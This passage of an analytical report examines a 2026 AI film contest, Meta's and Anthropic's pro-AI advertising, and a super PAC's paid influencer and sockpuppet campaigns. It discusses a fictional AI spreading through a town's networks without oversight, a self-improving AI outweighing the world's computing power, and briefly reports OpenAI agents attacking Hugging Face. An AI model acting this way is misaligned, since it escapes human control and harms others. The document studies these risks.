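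Google was involved in almost every stage. It issued its own call, sold a tool entrants could use, helped choose the 50 films and had an executive on the jury. It will also support the production of the winner through 100 ZEROS, its film initiative with Range. An Albanian news report, *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, says the initiative aims to finance hundreds of film projects and calls the winning film its first big test.

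These roles gave Google plenty of opportunity to favour flattering films about AI, but there is some evidence that it didn't impose its own choice of winner. The public could vote on the 50 films by repeatedly choosing which of two futures they preferred, and the jury's winner also came first in that vote. Google had helped to choose the 50 films, and perhaps people who vote in such a contest already like hopeful science fiction. Still, if the jury had forced through an unpopular advertisement, the voters would probably have preferred a different film.

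### *The Gifted*

The jury announced in Los Angeles on 25 September that *The Gifted* had won. An independent film-maker who goes by Jeff Synthesized made the trailer by himself with AI. The runners-up were *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*.

In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary. Mega writes that the resulting AI begins to affect the world in unexpected ways. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, gives a more soothing description, in which what emerges across the town's networks "quietly cares for his entire community". The Albanian report adds that the AI only asks and never commands.

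"The machine asks before it acts" would be a good condition for a hopeful future, because it is specific and people could check whether a real system met it. It also gives the townspeople some say in what happens, which is a goal of Foresight's tool AI scenario too.

But nobody in these summaries makes sure the machine keeps asking. A boy builds it, it spreads through a town's networks, and it turns out to be kind, apparently because his mother was. However gentle its voice, it would alarm an inspector for much the same reason that Amodei fears swarms of AI agents. The film's hopeful outcome seems to depend on lucky training data, which is close to Diamandis's own theory that machines turn out like the stories we feed them.

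The full film may address this. A three-minute trailer has little time to show inspectors, but a two-hour version could show the town saying no, and that could be its best scene.

Judging by Kelley and Inteligencia's descriptions, three of the other 50 films have even less to do with AI policy. In *Provenance*, set in 2160, a young ceramicist inherits her ancestors' memories through her craft and comes across one she can't hold. In *Somewhere Past Midnight*, two teenagers meet inside dreams they can order on demand. *Rock Rider* follows a space trucker who finds a stowaway carrying proof of alien life. These are Kelley's favourites, not a representative sample, but AI is only one of the 13 themes that the two list for the 50 films, alongside oceans, memory and first contact.

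These films would be rather ineffective as advertisements for AI. They are not conditional visions either. Technology has made the dreams and the asteroid haulage possible, but the descriptions leave out what people had to get right first, who could have stopped it, and what would have shown that it was going wrong. Few novels include all this, though the omission matters more here because Diamandis offered the films as a remedy for public fear, and a frightened viewer would want to know these things.

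### Marketing

Pinchbeck, in *NUMINA*, calls the competition "marketing designed to promote the possible benefits of technology and AI" at a time of growing discontent. He wrote this while announcing his own entry. He finds Diamandis's reported approval of mass surveillance "hideous" and says AI makes him queasy. But he has often failed to get money from institutions, and he couldn't resist tools that let him make a film without their backing.

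His trailer, also called *NUMINA*, begins six hundred years from now in a civilisation that has ended scarcity and disease. Its AI is a shared civic resource that no company or government owns. A stranded captain learns to rewrite history and tries to make himself absolute ruler. The heroine stops him by facing the childhood grief behind his wish for control. Pinchbeck's premise is that technology alone doesn't make a civilisation mature, and that empathy and restraint matter far more than computing power.

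That condition is awkward for a contest sponsored by companies that sell computing power. Pinchbeck's essay shows that the brief allowed film-makers to bring their own themes, but the organisers would have to reward critical films to show that they welcomed the criticism. His participation also helps the marketing, because a contest looks more open when sceptics enter it.

Diamandis defends the prize by arguing that dystopias already dominate the screen, though he supports this with three titles and no count. He challenged Quiroz-Gutierrez to name one positive film about technology. *The Martian*, in which engineering keeps a stranded astronaut alive, and *Big Hero 6*, which has a lovable robot nurse, both qualify. Still, Diamandis is probably right about films in which AI is the main subject, and funding more hopeful ones doesn't stop anyone from making dystopian ones.

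The backers of the two kinds of film have different financial interests, though. A studio that makes a film about murderous robots earns its money from tickets, whatever the audience later thinks of AI. Google earns money if people use AI, so it gains even from an AI-made trailer about ceramics, because the trailer shows what the tools can do. This may be the contest's most effective marketing, and Google can do it openly, with no propaganda in the script.

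It could also backfire. The reviewer in TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* called the trailer for *The Gifted* a stunning technical achievement but didn't want to see the film, mainly because of its dialogue and its not quite human look. The article also reports that searches for "movies with no AI" had risen by 345 per cent in a month, and searches for "movies made with AI" by 112 per cent. As the reviewer half admits, these percentages mean little without the original number of searches. But actors and editors have an obvious reason to dislike the film, whatever they think of its story about a machine that cares for everyone. Synthesized directed it, edited it and mixed the voices himself, which shows how few people a film-maker now needs to hire.

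Nobody appears to have measured whether the trailers changed what viewers think of AI. It will be easier to find out how the backers change the winning film. Investors often have a say in the script, and the entry for Synthesized included a written treatment, submitted before any of them had a stake in the film. If the filmmaker published it, viewers could check whether the finished film left out any of the dangers in the treatment.

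## Paid campaigns for optimism about AI

In July 2026 Meta and Anthropic both bought advertisements to change how people feel about AI. These ads are plainly public relations, so they are a useful comparison for the scenarios and stories that critics also call public relations. By then a lobby group had also been paying influencers to praise American AI, and it was much less open about it.

### Meta's optimists and dreamers

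Meta released a one-minute advertisement on 23 July. The ad is part of a larger campaign of paid advertising and "earned" media (unpaid press coverage), according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* quotes a Meta spokesperson, who said the company wanted to offer an alternative to "AI doomers" and their dystopian vision.

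The narrator mentions people who believe that AI will make us less connected and leave us behind. He replies, "We couldn't disagree more," but gives no reason. Viewers see a crowd walking, a couple dancing and someone scrolling through Facebook. The name of Meta's AI model, Muse Spark, appears briefly on a laptop, but Engadget's reviewer couldn't tell what it did for anybody in the film. Meta's smart glasses take up much of the last 15 seconds.

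The advertisement offers hardly any vision of the future. It doesn't promise a cure or mention losing control of AI, which is what most "doomers" fear. In *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), marketing scholars suggest that the nostalgic pictures draw attention away from such worries. One of them, Ana Babic Rosario, thinks Meta wants people to judge its AI by what Facebook once promised rather than by the company's recent reputation. Meta had just laid off 8,000 people, and some employees were suing it for allegedly using AI in the layoffs, which they said disproportionately affected workers on leave.

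Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made an argument for the company's campaign in an essay on 10 August. The essay's title, *The Future is for Everyone*, is the campaign's slogan. He promises everyone a personal AI agent, a tutor with "a PhD in every subject" and tools for starting a business. He also predicts more jobs and expects scientists to be able to cure or prevent all diseases well before the end of the century.

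Zuckerberg's main condition is that superintelligence must be widely distributed. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also writes that most other labs build AI for institutions, and that individuals will lose power if those labs lead, so in his account a good future depends partly on Meta beating its competitors. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with him about the value of open-source AI but objects that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

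Zuckerberg's case for safety is weaker than his case against monopoly. He argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use them, alignment "to individuals' interests" must have been solved. But people often adopt a product before anyone discovers its faults.

He is more candid about AI that improves itself. He accepts that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and might then outweigh everyone else. Suppose that it runs on a share f of the world's computing power and that nobody else gets the improvement. Its strength compared with everyone else's combined is then:

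100f / (1 − f)

With 1 per cent of the computing power, the system would roughly equal the rest of the world. Zuckerberg proposes that companies build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement and still devote "the significant majority" to people's own goals. But if one self-improving system had even 10 per cent, it would be about 11 times as strong as everyone else. His plan would therefore work only if the improvements spread quickly or several rival systems developed at once. He discusses the second possibility, but admits he sees no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent.

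Zuckerberg's essay allows for some delay. He warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, but he would give safety more time when that lead is large. He also gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. Neither Andreessen's manifesto nor Meta's advertisement includes anything similar.

### Anthropic's hard questions

Anthropic had announced its own campaign on 9 July, and its advertisement looks very different. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a shot of a burning house, followed by what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd as a voice asks whether people can trust AI. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" The film then cuts to a cemetery and ends with the line "There's hope in hard questions".

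The advertisement ran during a World Cup quarter-final, and many people online made fun of it. Sam Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire".

In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asks the public to send in their hardest questions about AI, and promises to publish what it does about them and to be clear about where it might fall short. It also mentions surveys of 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. The campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, has recordings of people the company met around the United States. One is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for a diagnosis and wonders whether AI could shorten such waits.

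Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to report, while Meta's advertisement makes no checkable promise. But asking a question doesn't commit a company to answering it. The film's most important question is the one about the brakes, and the film doesn't name anyone who could stop Anthropic.

Landymore thinks the company acts worried to convince people that "they're the good guys in the industry", which is probably part of the purpose. The advertisement is more honest about danger than Meta's, but it is just as much an advertisement. Advocates of hopeful visions therefore can't show that they aren't doing public relations just by pointing to the warnings they include.

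### Influencers for American AI

WIRED reported that Build American AI, a non-profit, had paid for a two-phase social media campaign. The non-profit is tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise unlimited money to spend on elections independently of the candidates).

In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. The Insider, a Russian-language news site that summarised WIRED's findings, describes an Instagram post of 1 April by Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers. She called for investment in American technology to keep the country ahead, create jobs and build a bright future for everyone. WIRED found that the post was labelled as an advertisement, with no mention of who had paid for it. By the time The Insider looked, someone had added a line about being proud to work with Build American AI.

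In the second phase, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented China's technological progress as a threat. In one suggested script, a parent has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and worries that China could obtain their children's data and take American jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that agencies encouraged influencers to talk about AI while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn such videos into political messaging.

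So the same organisation paid first for hopeful messages and then for fearful ones. Both support the conclusion that Americans should build more AI, which suggests that the campaigners cared more about that conclusion than about whether people felt hopeful or afraid.

Build American AI also used paid advertisements to recruit supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect people's contact details. The group then described the more than 500,000 people on its list, recruited for roughly a dollar each, as "grassroots" advocates. Some of the advertisements included the words "Congress must act now", so someone who wanted strict rules for AI could easily have signed up. In its template letter to legislators, however, Build American AI asks them to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

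Other campaigns are harder to attribute. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Few disclosed this, but one post carried an advertising label and mentioned Build American AI. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Build American AI, whose backers include OpenAI's president, is unlikely to have paid for those attacks, so the posts probably had several sponsors.

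In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link Leading the Future to fake accounts that mocked its opponents. One of these, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. The account began posting constantly about AI around the time the group started campaigning in public. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't by itself prove who ran the account.

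### Leading the Future's backers

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for August to December 2025, lists $50.3 million in income. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had given another $25 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

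Later totals vary. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) gives $125 million for the whole network, while Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million. The network itself had claimed more than $140 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The highest figure may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, but nobody outside knows how much others gave.

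Leading the Future says that executives at OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity support it. OpenAI told WIRED that it has no corporate ties to the committee or to Build American AI and gave them no money or other help. Palantir, a data analysis company, also denied funding them. These denials are compatible with the filings, because Brockman gave as an individual. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists among the committee's backers Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, who can also give without involving his company. But OpenAI's denial alone gives a poor idea of how close the committee is to the people who run OpenAI.

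When Leading the Future began, it said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world, according to Fortune (2025). But Koltai found two of its election advertisements that did not mention AI. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and the other called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The network's largest target was Alexander Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York, and Citation Needed reports that it spent $8.2 million against him.

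Supporters of regulation use the same method. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that wants AI safety rules. Koltai found that super PACs funded by the group praised Republicans to Republicans and Democrats to Democrats without mentioning AI.

The table compares the campaigns with the Foresight Institute's scenarios.

| Work | Who paid | Main message | Condition for a good future | How clear the source was |
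|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertisement | Meta | AI will bring people together | None | Meta's name is on it |
| Anthropic's advertisement | Anthropic | Facing hard questions is a reason for hope | Someone can stop AI if necessary (raised as a question) | Anthropic's name is on it |
| Influencers, first phase | Build American AI | American AI means jobs and a bright future | Americans invest in it | At least one post didn't name the payer at first |
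| Influencers, second phase | Build American AI | China is a threat | The United States stays ahead | Often unclear |
| AI Pathways | Foresight, probably with money from the Future of Life Institute | There are alternatives to racing for AGI | People keep control of AI tools, or spread defensive technology widely | Foresight's name is on it, but the share from each funder is unknown |

Foresight's scenarios suggest policies that people can argue about, while most of the paid campaigns offer a feeling, an enemy or a product.

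### Did the campaigns borrow from existential hope?

Zuckerberg's essay, Anthropic's announcement and website, and the published extracts from the influencer scripts do not mention the Foresight Institute, the Future of Life Institute or any of their scenarios.

Zuckerberg writes about "abundance" and a "positive AI future", phrases that advocates of existential hope favour. But Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, also favours the word "abundance". If Zuckerberg took the word from anyone, Andreessen was a closer source than Foresight.

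Zuckerberg's argument comes closest to Buterin's defensive acceleration (d/acc). Both men fear concentrated power and want people to secure computer systems quickly, and a critic could describe Meta's plan as d/acc without the soft pause. However, Meta has long supported open-source AI, and there is no sign that Zuckerberg took the idea from Buterin. They also disagree on an essential point, since Zuckerberg relies on many competing AI systems to keep one another in check and Buterin doubts that they would.

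Advocacy and lobbying have some connections through people and money. Horowitz helped pay for both Leading the Future and the Future Vision XPRIZE, the film contest that Foresight recommended to its followers. An Anthropic employee contributed to AI Pathways. However, there is no evidence that the contest's films or Foresight's scenarios influenced any of the campaigns. Private emails or agency contracts might still reveal a link.

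The Future of Life Institute didn't treat Meta as an ally. Aguirre told the Associated Press that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", and called for a pause and for controllable tools instead. He objected to Meta's vision itself, and didn't accuse the company of taking his institute's vision and leaving out the conditions.

Leading the Future's choice of messages weakens the claim that accelerationists co-opt hopeful visions. It had plenty of money and a strong incentive to use whatever worked, and anyone could quote the hopeful scenarios, but its network campaigned on China, jobs and party loyalty. A story about seed co-ops may make a poor advertisement, or campaigners may be able to write their own promises without Foresight's help. Either way, it would have made little difference to them if a think tank had stopped publishing hopeful scenarios.

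### Public opinion

The campaigns faced a public that was wary of AI. In *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, Wilkins (2026) cites Pew Research figures, published in March, showing that 40 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and only 16 per cent expected a positive one. He also cites a Gallup poll in which about three quarters of respondents opposed large data centres near their homes.

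Opposition to new data centres grew while Meta, Anthropic and Build American AI were campaigning. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 61 per cent of US adults opposed new data centres in their area in August, up 12 percentage points since March.

This doesn't prove that the campaigns failed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and opposition might have grown even more without the advertisements. None of these advertisements was mainly about data centres. To measure the campaigns' effect, researchers would need to know what people would have thought without them.

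Build American AI's next campaign could make it easier to measure whether such advertisements work. At the end of August Bloomberg reported that the group would spend millions of dollars on advertisements for data centres in several states, including Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opposition to data centres then rose from 60 to 64 per cent in those states and from 58 to 65 per cent in similar states without the advertisements. The smaller rise, of four points rather than seven, would be some evidence that the advertisements worked. The comparison would mislead if the group had chosen its states because opinion there was already changing differently from opinion elsewhere.

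### Experiments with hopeful and fearful messages

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it does now, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their worries.

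Participants in the experiments worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against one part of the charge that talk of extinction is public relations, namely that it draws attention away from present problems. A critic could reply that journalists and legislators have more limited attention than survey respondents, which the experiments didn't test.

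The main findings concern the alarming headlines, so they are much less informative about hopeful visions. People can also change how worried they are without changing what they want governments to do. Someone who reads about a new cancer treatment may worry less about AI but still want inspectors to license it. Someone who reads about extinction may want strict rules, or may decide that their own country should build AI first. A headline is also very little exposure compared with a feature film or a year of advertising.

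Research on election advertising suggests that a single advertisement usually has little effect. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The advertisements had small effects on people's views of the candidates and how they planned to vote, whichever side paid and whichever party the viewers supported. Advertisements about AI might have larger effects, because voters already knew a great deal about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while many people have thought much less about AI.

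Small effects are hard to detect. If about half the public supports a policy, an experiment that compares two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ 4 / d²

Here d is the change in support that the researchers hope to find, and groups of the size given by the formula provide an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A change of 5 percentage points requires about 1,600 people in each group (4 ÷ 0.05²), while a change of 2 points requires 10,000. An experiment with a few hundred people could therefore easily miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

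Researchers could test whether hopeful visions win acceptance for AI by showing Meta's advertisement to one group, Anthropic's to another, and an unrelated film to a third. Two more groups would read a Foresight scenario, one with its conditions and one without. A month later, everyone would be asked whether they would support a licence for large AI systems or a data centre near their home. If the two groups of readers gave the same answers, the conditions would have made little difference to what people wanted.

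Meta and Anthropic may already have some evidence on whether their advertisements make people more willing to accept AI, because large companies often test advertisements on viewers before buying airtime. Anthropic has promised to report publicly on its progress with the hard questions, and it could include any such results for its own film.

<!-- Note to the editor: no research page covered Hoes and Gilardi (PNAS, 2025) or Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020). Both accounts rest on general knowledge of the published abstracts and need a check. The effect sizes you asked for, any results for the headlines about benefits, and any measure of support for regulation are missing for the same reason. WIRED's original report was not available, so its findings come from The Insider and IBTimes UK. The Pew, Gallup and Annenberg figures are second-hand. Nobody searched systematically for links by people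 or money between the campaigns and existential-hope groups; the "no borrowing" finding covers only the campaign texts named in the section. -->
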